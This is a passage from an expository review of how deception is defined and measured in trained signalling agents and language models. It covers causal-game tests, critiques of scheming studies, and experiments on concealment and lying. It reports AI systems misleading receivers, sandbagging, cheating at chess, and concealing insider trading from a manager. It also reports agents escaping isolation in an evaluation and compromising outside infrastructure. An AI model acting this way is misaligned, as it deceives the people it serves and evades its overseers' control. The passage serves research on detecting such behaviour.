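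Without the restriction, the sender does best to report the next number in those rounds and the correct number otherwise. The receiver still does best to follow the message, which is right 90% of the time. Unlike in the war game, the belief scores also show that the sender misleads. When the sender reports the wrong number, the probability that a calibrated receiver assigns to the correct number falls from 1/3 to 1/10, a loss of 1.74 bits.

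To check a policy, the program goes through every possible setting of the game. In each one, it compares the policy with a reference policy known to be safe to determine whether the sender intends to cause the receiver's decision. It also checks whether each agent believes the proposition and whether the proposition is true. The policy counts as deceptive if it meets all the conditions in at least one setting. Checking every setting is easy in these games because the type has only two values in the war game, and the betting game has six combinations of number and reward condition.

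Sahbane and colleagues trained the sender in three ways, always against a receiver with a fixed policy. Some runs had no restriction. Others used a path-specific objective, which removes the arrow from the sender's action to the receiver's decision during training, so the sender can't learn to influence the receiver. The rest used a shield, which starts with the safe reference policy and replaces it with a better one only if the new policy passes the deception check.

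| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Deceptive, optimal reward | Deceptive, optimal reward |
| Path-specific objective | Not deceptive, best honest reward | Not deceptive, suboptimal reward |
| Shield | Not deceptive, best honest reward | Not deceptive, best honest reward |

In the war game, the payoffs imply that honesty lowers the sender's average from 2.9 to 2.8. Both methods work in this game because a sender that can't influence the receiver still earns more by defending when strong and retreating when weak. In the betting game, the sender can earn rewards only through the receiver's bet. Removing the arrow leaves the sender nothing to learn, and the receiver can only guess. The shield blocks the deceptive policy but still lets the sender send useful messages.

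The experiments show that a program can apply the definition, but they reveal little about larger systems. Sahbane and colleagues point out that both games last one time step, that the optimal policies can be found without training, and that checking every setting could become intractable in realistic problems. They also don't know whether the shield will converge to good policies in general. The shield also needs a safe policy to start from, which may be hard to identify in a signaling code that nobody designed.

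Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the hidden-role game Among Us, cites causal game models as a precedent. It treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes, and measures its effect on game results. Measuring these effects doesn't show whether a player would have acted differently if the votes had been certain anyway.

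### Policies that are not in equilibrium

The 2022 definition requires an equilibrium, but the running example is a snapshot from the middle of training. In every equilibrium of that game, the receiver always rejects. The sender then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no incentive to influence the receiver, and therefore none to deceive. The original definition can't cover the sender's use of m1 in Bad, which occurs only before the game reaches an equilibrium.

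An experimenter can still make the final comparison on a snapshot by keeping the sender's policy fixed and checking whether the receiver would act differently if it saw the state. In the running example, the receiver would act differently only in the 1/6 of episodes where the sender sends m1 in Bad. These are also the episodes where the message misleads by the log score. The next table shows that this match is specific to the example. As before, q is the share of Bad rounds in which the sender sends m1, and the frozen receiver keeps the beliefs that were correct when q was 1/4.

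| Receiver | q | Message lowers the probability of the true state | Seeing the state would change the action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Calibrated | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Frozen | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At q = 3/4, the calibrated receiver always rejects, so m1 in the Bad state misleads it without changing its action. Seeing the state would change its action only in the Good state, where m1 has moved its beliefs towards the truth. The two tests therefore flag no episodes in common. An experimenter who reports only how often revealing the state changes the action could blame the sender for episodes in which its message was mildly helpful.

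At q = 1, seeing the state would change the frozen receiver's action twice as often as the calibrated receiver's, although the sender's policy is the same with both. The 2022 definition avoids this problem by assuming that the receiver responds optimally. For a trained receiver, the experimenter should also run the comparison with a copy retrained against the current sender, to see how much of the difference comes from the receiver's failure to adapt.

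### Changes that require retraining

Letting the receiver see the state takes one more arrow in a causal diagram, but a trained network with no input for the state needs a new input and further training. A test for an incentive to deceive should keep the sender frozen during this training. A test for an incentive to signal has to let both agents learn in the modified game, because that incentive is defined in terms of that game's equilibria.

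The retrained receiver may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the state, such as a different random seed or more training. A useful control is to retrain another copy whose extra input contains states from other rounds. That input gives the copy no information about the current state, so any differences between its actions and the original's come from retraining alone.

Intention is also hard to test in the running example. The CoinRun agents could see that the coin was in front of them, and GPT-4 could read that an ambulance was on its way, but the sender sees only the state. If the experimenter forces the receiver to accept every time, the sender's input doesn't change, so it keeps sending m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds. A naive use of the behavioural test would suggest that the sender doesn't intend the receiver to accept.

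Retraining the sender with acceptance certain doesn't solve the problem, because every message then earns 1 and the sender has no reason to change. The war game avoids this tie because a weak sender prefers to retreat when it is safe. In the running example, the experimenter could subtract a small amount, say 0.05, from the sender's reward for sending m1 in Bad. With the usual receiver, m1 in Bad would still earn 0.95 and m2 would earn 0, so the message should survive retraining. If acceptance were certain, m1 would earn 0.95 and m2 would earn 1, so a sender that used m1 only to gain acceptance should drop it. A sender that also received a bonus of more than 0.05 for sending m1 would keep it.

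This retraining test shows which rewards sustain the policy. An urn-based learner would pass it just as a neural network would, because changing the reward changes which balls the learner adds to its urns. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a broad behavioural definition of deception can be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse to show that deception explains why a model selected a behaviour.

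### Choosing the diagram and the alternatives

The experimenter also has to draw the right diagram. In a simulated game, the code specifies how states, messages and payoffs are connected, but the experimenter still chooses which facts to treat as variables. Suppose a sender's message carries information about two facts that both affect the receiver's decision. If the receiver observes one of them, the sender can still influence the receiver through the other. Under the 2022 definition, the sender then has no incentive to signal either fact, and therefore none to deceive the receiver about either. To detect such an incentive, the experimenter would have to combine the two facts into a single variable.

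Whether the sender intends an outcome also depends on which alternative policy it is compared with. In the war game, the honest policy is a natural choice because each type has an action it prefers, but a learned code has no such default. In the running example, an honest sender could use m1 for Good and m2 for Bad, or the reverse, and either code would fully reveal the state to a receiver that had learned it. The current receiver accepts only after m1, so the reversed code would earn the sender 2/3, more than the 1/2 it earns now. The inequality then holds without fixing any outcomes, so the sender intends nothing relative to this alternative. The same is true relative to a policy that always sends m1, which would earn 1.

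If the alternative always sends m2, it earns 0, and the inequality holds only if the receiver accepts in every round where it accepts now. The sender then also intends the receiver to accept in Good, where the message is helpful. The formal definition requires only one suitable alternative from the set, so adding policies to the set can create new intentions but can't remove any. The experimenter should therefore report the whole set and, for each intended outcome, the alternative that made it count as intended.

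## Errors in reading intent into a learned code

A sender can regularly mislead its receiver, and gain by it, without aiming to create a false belief. An experimenter has to rule out several simpler causes, some unrelated to the receiver, before concluding that the sender meant to mislead.

### The precedent of ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach human language to apes. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) is repeating that project's mistakes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers recorded impressive feats like this without working out how often they would occur by chance.

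The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded every exchange and counted the signs, he found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they expected. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange, with no syntax. Terrace suggested that the apes had simply learned that frantic signing made treats arrive sooner.

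Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in many studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and lack of control conditions. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. A model that was just following instructions would do the same. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might also have been playing badly.

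It is easy to make the same errors with learned codes, and counting helps here too. In 600 rounds of the running example, about 400 are Bad, and the sender sends m1 in about 100 of those. A sender that chose between m1 and m2 by flipping a coin would send m1 in about 200 of them. Someone searching the logs for m1 in Bad would therefore find about twice as many apparent lies from the random sender.

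### Simpler causes of a misleading message

Suppose the sender also has to act, and in a quarter of Bad rounds its best action is the one it takes in Good. If it uses the same hidden layers for actions and messages, training does little to make those layers separate these rounds from Good ones, so the sender may send m1 in both. The pattern would match the running example even if the messages never reached a receiver. Lowe and colleagues found that messages still tracked actions when they scrambled the channel throughout training. The same control works here, because if the misleading pattern still appears with a scrambled channel, the receiver's response can't have produced it. Each run may use different symbols, so the experimenter should check which message is most common in Good.

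A sender with fewer messages than states has to use one message for several states. If it always sends the same message in a given state, that message can't lower a calibrated receiver's belief in the true state, because the sender uses it at least as often in that state as overall. But the receiver may still act wrongly. Suppose three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the sender uses one message for the first two, which gives them posteriors of 0.71 and 0.29. A receiver that has to match its act to the state will choose the first act and be wrong whenever the second state occurs, even if the sender has the same payoffs as the receiver. To test whether the shortage of messages caused the error, the experimenter can add a symbol and retrain. A sender with shared payoffs then has a reason to separate the states, while one that gains from the confusion does not.

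Agents with enough signals for every state don't always learn a separate signal for each one. Skyrms and Barrett describe a game with three equally likely states, three signals and shared payoffs. The agents can get stuck using signal 1 for the first two states and signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for the third. Under simple reinforcement learning, such codes become more common as the states' frequencies become more unequal. Training with several random seeds shows whether agents use one signal for two states because of the payoffs or because of one unlucky run.

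Agents in training try some messages at random, and this exploration can also produce misleading messages. It doesn't explain why the sender in the running example sends m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds, because random choices between the two symbols would also produce m2 in a quarter of Good rounds, and the sender never sends m2 in Good. To exclude exploration, the experimenter can switch off the added randomness while keeping the sender's learned probabilities. If the channel is noisy, the experimenter should also score the message before noise is added.

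Pairing agents from different training runs can produce behaviour that passes the tests for functional deception. Suppose a sender trained with shared payoffs uses m1 for Good and m2 for Bad, and the experimenter pairs it with a receiver that learned the reverse. When the state is Bad, the sender sends m2, the receiver becomes certain that the state is Good, and it accepts. Under the payoffs of the running example, the sender would average 2/3 with this receiver, twice what it would earn with a receiver that had learned its code, but nothing in its training rewarded a false belief. Swapping the symbols before they reach the receiver restores perfect communication, which shows that the two agents had learned different conventions. With larger codes, the experimenter should test each sender with its own training partner as well as with partners from other runs.

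An analyst's decoder, a model that translates messages into states, can also create apparent lies. If it outputs only the most probable state, it will translate the shared message from the three-state example as "state 1". The analyst will then count 29% of that message's uses as lies, even though the sender indicated only that the state was one of the first two. A decoder that outputs probabilities avoids this error, but the analyst still has to check that the receiver uses the code the way the decoder translates it. If the decoder gives two messages the same translation, swapping them should not change the receiver's actions.

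### Whether a learned message can be false

Even a good decoder doesn't establish that m1 is a lie in Bad, because m1 can be a lie only if it has a literal meaning that the state can fail to match. Skyrms and Barrett distinguish a signal's propositional content, which can be true or false, from the information it carries, which depends on everything that accompanies it. "Wolf" keeps its meaning however often the boy in the fable raises a false alarm, because the meaning comes from situations where speaker and listener have the same interests. In their model, nature picks a context as well as a state, and the sender observes both. A signal is false when the sender uses it outside contexts of common interest, in a state that doesn't fit its content.

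The running example has no contexts of common interest, so on this account m1 has no literal content that could be false. To add some of these contexts, suppose the sender gets the same payoffs as the receiver in three-quarters of rounds, chosen at random, and earns 1 for every acceptance in the rest. Only the sender sees which kind of round it is. It sends m1 in Good and m2 in Bad when interests coincide, and always sends m1 when they conflict.

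The sender still uses m1 in every Good round and a quarter of Bad rounds, so the receiver's posteriors and actions are the same as before. But m1 now means "Good", because the sender uses it that way when interests coincide, so it is false when the sender sends it in Bad. The two policies now also form an equilibrium. A log of states, messages and actions would look identical in the two games, so you can't tell from the log whether m1 is false.

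Skyrms and Barrett simulated how a sender could learn to use a code this way. They based the model on capuchin monkeys, some of which give false alarm calls to scare others away from food. First, a sender and receiver built from urns learned an alarm code with shared rewards. Then they added an "executive" to the sender, with one urn for ordinary rounds and another for rounds when it was safe to lie. The executive could either let the usual signal through or replace it with the predator signal. Lying was safe in a quarter of rounds, and in those the sender was rewarded if the receiver fled.

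After a million more plays, lying when there was a safe chance had a success rate of 0.896. In about 97% of simulations, the receiver did nearly as well as possible, acting correctly in just under 75% of rounds. When chances to lie were much more common, the lies eventually undermined the code. Skyrms and Barrett write that the senders "knew they were lying". In the model, that knowledge consists of a separate urn for the context and access to the learned code. The sender has no representation of what the receiver believes.

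Other theories assign content differently. *Propositional content in signalling systems* relies on the nearest separating equilibrium. Skyrms and Barrett object that this could make signal 2 in the three-signal game above mean the second state, although the sender uses it only in the third. They also discuss a proposal that derives content from the states in which a signal benefits both agents compared with no signal. By that rule, m1 means "Good" even in the original running example, because both agents gain from it in Good and only the sender gains in Bad. But if the sender used m1 in three-quarters of Bad rounds, the receiver would always reject, neither agent would benefit, and m1 would lose its content.

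Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offer another account, designed for mimicry. Contrary to their earlier verdict on fireflies, they now hold that mimicry misleads and deceives receivers, even though a receiver correctly learns that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023) argue in *Deception as Mimicry* that deception requires a false representation in the receiver. They say a deceptive trait partially copies something else, and its function is to produce the same representation as the original would, but with false content. Signalling games don't usually include this condition because they specify payoffs and policies but not what the players represent.

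A trained receiver has internal states, but their content is open to dispute. On one theory that Artiga and Paternotte consider, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of accompanying. The receiver's activations after m1 are then false in Bad if training gave them the function of accompanying Good, but accurate in both states if their function is to register that Good has a probability of two-thirds. The earlier test with varied payoffs can show whether the receiver treats m1 as graded evidence for Good.

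### Four mistaken inferences about language models

Even when a message's meaning is settled, the sender's intent is a separate question. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, an unreviewed preprint of September 2026 by the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov, examines this question for language models. It begins with a machine that completes a statement by flipping two coins, one for whether it will trade on insider information and one for whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the resulting statement is that it will trade and won't admit it. If the machine acts accordingly, its behaviour looks deceptive, but the second coin has no connection with the first or with anything the user believes. Biasing the coins would make this outcome more common without adding any intent.

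Shkolnikov identifies four mistaken inferences that researchers can make from such behaviour.

| Name | What the researcher observes | What the researcher wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A model later reports a choice | It had made that choice before the question |
| Selection misattribution | A model gives a false answer | It ranked that answer above the true one |
| Utility misattribution | A model favours a false answer | It does so because misleading someone pays |
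| Emergence misattribution | A model deceives in a new setting | It developed the strategy independently |

He tested these distinctions on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, by reading the probability of each answer before the model produced one. In the first experiment, a guessing game, the prompt listed ten options, told the model to choose one secretly, and included the reply "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When a later question asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt specified the secret choice, that option received about 99.9% of the probability.

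Luo and colleagues asked models about their secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted changes in the answers as drifting beliefs. But Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed and almost none when the prompt had specified one.

In the second experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a 20-line equipment log. The usual sampling rules, which discard unlikely words, still allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. About a fifth of the sampled answers in those cases were false, some even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability. When a random selector outside the model chose the answers, 53% were false.

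The other main experiments adapt a stock-trading test by Scheurer and colleagues. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether it had received non-public information. The table shows how much each change to the prompt raised the probability of the answer that conceals the tip, in percentage points.

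| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Amy doesn't already know about the tip (average) | 33 | 13 |
| The same, with positively framed questions | 59 | 25 |
| The same, with negatively framed questions | 8 | 1 |
| Alpha's objective is to maximise returns, and concealment protects its gains | 12 | 9 |
| Alpha has the same objective, but concealment forfeits its gains | 3 | 4 |
| Concealment benefits Alpha, a fictional character | 1 | 3 |
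| Concealment raises the model's own score in the experiment | 6 | 11 |
| The prompt states the tactic of concealment, not just a motive for it | 48 | 24 |
| The same, after the model reasons, with any stated answer cut | 36 | 29 |

The first result is the best evidence that misleading someone can affect a model's choice, because the payoffs were neutral and only Amy's knowledge changed. But the size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is worded, and a follow-up experiment failed to show that the effect works through the model's representation of Amy's beliefs.

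The results on payoffs are weaker. If the model were pursuing Alpha's stated objective, that objective should have reduced concealment when concealment lowered the payoff, but concealment still rose slightly. The models failed some of the checks on whether they had registered the payoff rules, so Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory. The test of where the tactic came from was not preregistered. It shows that a motive had less effect than explicit instructions to conceal, but not that models can't work out the tactic themselves.

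Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows that the model has a deceptive objective of its own, because prompts or training data could have supplied it. This standard may be impossible to meet. Apart from random sampling, training and input determine a network's response, so a critic can always trace an objective to one of them.

### Which of the four apply to learned codes

Utility misattribution applies directly because a sender can favour a misleading message for reasons unrelated to the receiver's response, such as imprecise observation of the state.

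Selection misattribution needs a different test. By Shkolnikov's criterion, the sender in the running example prefers m2 in Bad, because it sends m2 with probability 3/4 and m1 with probability only 1/4. Each m1 in Bad would then be an accident of sampling. But m1 is the message that earns the reward, and training is making it more common. In games, the probability of a message can itself be the strategy, as when a poker player bluffs with only some weak hands. The experimenter should therefore ask whether rewards maintain or raise the probability of m1, not whether m1 is the most probable message.

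An agent may send a message that seems to announce its action before it has committed to one. In the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues, an agent sent a message and then acted. If the agent usually follows a message with action A but this time chooses B, an observer might accuse it of breaking a promise. To check whether the agent had committed to an action, the experimenter can save its state just after the message and sample the action many times from that state. If the action varies, the agent had not settled on one when it sent the message.

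Emergence misattribution is simpler for agents trained from scratch because they have no human text from which to copy a lie. The experimenter chose the rewards and can check whether they directly rewarded misleading messages. In Rescue the General, the designers supplied the red player's strategy by giving it a bonus for deception. The green player also deceived but earned no bonus for it, which is better evidence that a strategy arose in training, although the designers still set the rewards that favoured it.

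### Positive tests of intent

Once the experimenter has excluded the simpler causes, three further tests can show whether a misleading message depends on its effect on the receiver.

**Varying what the sender gains by being believed can test whether perceptual error alone explains its signals.** The game with two kinds of round already varies this gain. The sender should use m1 in Bad when it gains from acceptance and m2 when it doesn't. A sender that misreads Bad as Good one time in four, and reports what it sees, would use m1 equally often in both kinds of round. If the sender uses m1 in Bad more often when it gains from acceptance, perceptual error can't be the whole explanation. If it doesn't, the experimenter still has to check that the sender's network registers the kind of round, as Shkolnikov did for the payoff rules in his prompts.

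**The experimenter can vary what the receiver already knows.** In some rounds, the receiver sees the state for itself, and the sender can observe this. In those rounds, the sender gains nothing by sending m1 in Bad, so the experimenter should again subtract 0.05 from its reward for doing so, to break the tie with m2. The next table gives the share of Bad rounds in which each of three policies uses m1.

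| Sender's policy | Interests conflict, receiver uninformed | Interests conflict, receiver informed | Interests coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends m1 to gain acceptance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends m1 for a bonus paid in conflict rounds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports what it sees, but misreads a quarter of Bad rounds | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first two policies differ only when the receiver is informed. A sender that drops m1 in those rounds is responding to whether the message can work. Of these tests, this one comes closest to the definition of intentional deception. But the sender may have learned only that m1 doesn't increase its reward when a particular input is on. A learner with eight urns, one for each combination of state, kind of round and receiver's knowledge, could pass both tests.

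The experimenter could also inform the receiver in a way that the sender never encountered in training. The urn-based learner has no urn for this case. If a neural network stops sending m1 before it receives any new rewards, it has generalised across ways of being informed. That would be better evidence that it tracks what the receiver knows, though the new input might simply resemble the old one.

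A control population trained with shared payoffs tests whether the conflict of interest causes the misleading messages. The architecture, number of messages, exploration and sender's view of the state should stay the same. If misleading messages are just as common in the control population, the conflict didn't cause them. If they disappear, the conflict was necessary, but the test doesn't show whether the sender represents the receiver's beliefs. Since each population learns its own code, the experimenter should compare belief scores and actions instead of particular symbols.

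This test also needs several runs. Suppose misleading messages appear in all five runs with conflicting payoffs and in none of the five with shared payoffs. If the payoffs made no difference, the chance that all five misleading runs would fall in the conflict group is 1 in 252. With three runs of each kind and the same split, it would be 1 in 20.

### Whether intent matters for risk

The sender's intent may make little difference to someone harmed by a misleading message. *AI Deception* leaves intent out of its definition so that researchers can identify deception by its effects. It uses three observable marks to distinguish strategy from error: a strategic signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and interventions show that it changes the receiver's beliefs and actions to the sender's advantage. In the game with two kinds of round,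 the message m1 has all three marks when sent in Bad rounds. A reference that a model invents because it lacks the real one may have none of them.

The survey still uses some mental terms. Its formal definition requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, though not necessarily from the truth. For a learned code, an experimenter could replace the sender's belief with the probabilities implied by what the sender observed.

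Summerfield and colleagues accept that the ability to scheme creates a risk even if a model doesn't tend to use it, but they consider that risk to be of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This argument is less useful for learned codes, since a sender trained only on rewards may have no input for instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because its consequences could be catastrophic. They think that lowering the standard of evidence when the stakes are high encourages groupthink and confirmation bias. The stakes can still affect what people do, since a laboratory can isolate a system on weak evidence of deception without claiming that the evidence is strong. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that rapid progress in AI sometimes justifies publishing preliminary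 results before researchers have run every control.

AI agents' behavior can show that they are dangerous without showing what they intended. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and compromised outside infrastructure, including that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov considers this strong evidence of dangerous capabilities and poor control, but not of malicious or deceptive agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the agents working on it.

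The remedy for a misleading message depends on its cause. If the sender observes the state imprecisely, a better sensor will help. If the sender gains from false acceptances, the designer has to change the sender's payoffs or let the receiver check the state. Neither remedy requires knowing whether the sender represents the receiver's beliefs, but knowing this would help predict how the sender will behave in new situations. A sender that tracked those beliefs could find misleading messages that training had never rewarded, while a learner with one urn per situation could find them only by chance.

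## What has been measured in trained populations

Researchers reported deceptive signals among artificial agents almost a decade before deep networks were trained to communicate. The agents were simulated robots, each with a single blue light, and their signals evolved over generations instead of being learned from reward.

### Robots that lit up away from food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed colonies of ten robots in an arena with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the coloured paper beneath them. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the food and lost one if it was on the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light without losing points. The other robots could see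 this light, but the researchers had not assigned it a meaning.

A neural network with 30 weights used each robot's sensor readings to control its wheel speeds and light. The weights started at random values, and the researchers bred the robots for 500 generations through selection, recombination and mutation. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times with blue lights and 20 times with the lights disabled.

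Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that revealed the food helped its colony but attracted competitors. When the robots were identical and selection acted on whole colonies, useful codes evolved. Robots lit up mainly near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and mainly near the poison in the other eight. In all but one run, the other robots approached the light when it marked food and avoided it when it marked poison.

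Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, yet in 17 of those runs robots still tended to approach blue light. Their colonies did significantly worse than colonies with disabled lights. Floreano and colleagues call the strategy deceptive.

They also suggest how it arose. Early in evolution, robots lit up at random. As they became better at finding food, they crowded around it, so blue light was brightest there and selection favoured robots that approached the light. Once others followed the light, a robot could reduce competition by lighting up away from the food. In a separate experiment, robots forced to light up at random also evolved an attraction to blue light, which supports the first half of this account.

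The robots' movements show that the signal changed their actions, but not that it misled any of them about where the food was, because each robot sees the combined light of all the others. Suppose eight robots sit at the food, each lit 10% of the time, while two wander elsewhere, each lit 30% of the time. On average, 0.8 lights would be on at the food and 0.6 across the rest of the arena, which is much larger. Approaching blue light would still be a good way to find food, even though a robot at the food is lit only a third as often as one elsewhere.

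The poor performance of the colonies with lights suggests that the lights did some harm, but the colonies without lights had evolved separately for 500 generations, so the comparison can't show whether a particular signal caused a loss. It also can't show that senders gained, because every robot both sends and receives, and the colony's score averages over all of them. To test for a gain, the experimenter could switch off one robot's light and record how that robot's own score changes.

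### What the robots' light revealed

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, went back to unrelated robots selected as individuals and measured how much the light revealed. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quadrants of its view from brightest to darkest in blue and recorded which one contained the food. If p1 to p4 are the shares of time that the food was in each rank, their index is

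I = 1 − H(p1, p2, p3, p4) ÷ H(1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

where H is the Shannon entropy. The index is 0 if blue light is unrelated to the direction of the food and 1 if it predicts that direction perfectly.

The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. Full uncertainty about which of the four quadrants holds the food is 2 bits, so this amounts to 0.24 bit of information. The light would provide that much if, for example, the food were in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time instead of 25%, and equally often in each of the other three. The index then fell steeply until generation 46 as the robots evolved to light up less, especially near food.

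An index based on entropy can't distinguish light that points towards food from light that points away. It would also be about 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quadrant only 4% of the time. Mitri and colleagues' second test, which helps with this, placed a robot near a stationary robot with its light on and recorded how often the first robot approached or retreated over repeated trials. The share of approaches minus the share of retreats gives a score between −1 and 1. Attraction averaged 0.2 when robots lit up at random and 0.06 when their use of the light could evolve, and it stayed above zero until generation 500. Selection would be unlikely to have preserved this attraction for more than 450 generations if blue light usually led away from food, so the light probably still pointed weakly towards food.

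The robots therefore mostly evolved to conceal information. A robot that lit up in an empty part of the arena could still mislead another that approached it, but the study didn't score individual signals.

Concealment was also incomplete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback in which robots respond less to the light as it becomes less informative, so lighting up near food harms the sender less. Their data support this explanation only modestly: the correlation between the robots' response to light and the strength of selection against lighting up near food averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Still, selection acted against lighting up near food, which is evidence that senders gained by not doing so.

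Neither study gives any reason to suspect that the robots meant to mislead each other, because their controllers had no way to represent what another robot believes. The networks connected sensors to wheels and light with no layer in between. In the 2007 design, the only memory was a trace of recent contact with food or poison that faded within seconds.

### When the agents' targets move apart

In the robot studies, breeding determined whether the robots' interests conflicted. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks and varied the conflict between them in steps. The sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the receiver's target is always b degrees further round than the sender's. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. Each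 agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target. At b = 0° the two agents have the same target, and at b = 180° any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

If the symbols carry no information, the receiver's chosen point will miss each target by 90° on average. An average error below 90° therefore shows that the symbols carried information and that the receiver used it, since it had no other source of information about the target.

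Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small networks at seven values of b. For each value, they tried 100 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the lowest combined error for the two agents. This error rose with b. Communication was effective at low values, became erratic and negligible at 120°, and gave no lasting benefit at 180°. These results show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce informative codes when interests partly conflict. Crawford and Sobel had proved in 1982 that messages in equilibrium also become less informative as interests diverge.

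The combined error fell when the sender could send any number instead of one of a few symbols, suggesting better communication. But at 120° and 150° the receiver landed almost exactly on its own target, leaving the sender with an error close to b, which was worse than if its messages had been uninformative. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, meaning that one agent exploits the channel at the other's expense. Here the receiver exploited the sender, whereas studies of misleading messages are meant to detect senders exploiting receivers.

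The sum of the two agents' errors doesn't measure how evenly they benefit. At b = 120°, a receiver that picks its own target has an error of 0° and the sender has an error of 120°, while a receiver that picks the midpoint gives both an error of 60°. Both pairs add up to 120°, but the sum of squared errors is 14,400 for the first and 7,200 for the second. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore recommend using the sum of squared errors to choose training settings, though they warn that even the best run by this measure may involve exploitation.

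The experiment shows that receivers acted on messages and that senders could gain from this when interests overlapped enough. It didn't measure how individual messages affected receivers' beliefs, and some symbols can mislead for certain targets even when the average error is below 90°. Counting which targets accompany each symbol would reveal these symbols, but the counts would have to be recent because the agents' policies generally kept changing.

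The researchers also found an agent that learned to withhold information. They rebuilt a negotiation game by Cao and colleagues, in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items that each values differently. When neither agent could see the other's proposals, agent A, which goes first, took most of the value. Adding a channel for sending messages without penalty barely changed this result.

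To find out why the agents failed to communicate, the researchers replaced the free messages with a mask that let each agent reveal or hide each part of its proposal. B tended to reveal its proposals, while A hid everything. Hiding helped A, because the split was much more even when both agents could see all the proposals. The failure to communicate therefore didn't come from difficulty in learning a code.

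A's policy withheld information from B, but a mask can only remove information, so A could not send B anything false. The researchers then changed the rules so that a deal required an agent to repeat the other's last proposal. Both agents now did badly without communication, and they learned to use the free messages and gained from them.

### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) studied a case like the frozen receiver in the running example. They first trained a cooperative team, then held its policies fixed while training a self-interested agent that shared the team's communication channel. The team couldn't adjust to the new agent during this stage, which gives an advantage to a sender that tries to deceive it.

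Blumenkamp and Prorok report the conditions under which adversarial communication emerged. They compared rewards with and without the adversarial messages over 100 episodes, both for the team and for the self-interested agent. If removing the messages changes the team's reward and nothing else differs, the messages must have affected someone's actions. The change in the self-interested agent's reward shows whether it gained from the messages.

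Blumenkamp and Prorok also interpreted the messages after training and found signs of "devious encodings". This doesn't by itself show that the messages moved the team's beliefs away from the truth. They leave the study of equilibria to future work, so their results don't show how such messages fare once both sides have adapted.

### Language models that announce attacks

Language models start with words that have accepted meanings, so if an agent announces an attack on one neighbour and then attacks another, an experimenter can see the mismatch without decoding anything. But the mismatch doesn't show that any receiver believed the announcement.

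In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 GPT-5 mini agents play a resource game for up to 40 turns. Each agent built industry and armies and could attack neighbours to seize their industry. Industry and armies depleted a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if the biosphere ran out. The agents followed prompts and received no training in the game. The researchers falsely told them that green industry could restore the biosphere.

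In most conditions, agents could tell their neighbours whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did. They classified 44% of declarations as lies when the prompt didn't give permission to lie, and 65% when it did. They divided the lies into three types:

- **Bluff:** the agent announces an attack but attacks nobody.
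- **Diversion:** the agent announces one target but attacks another.
- **Backstab:** the agent announces that it won't attack, then attacks.

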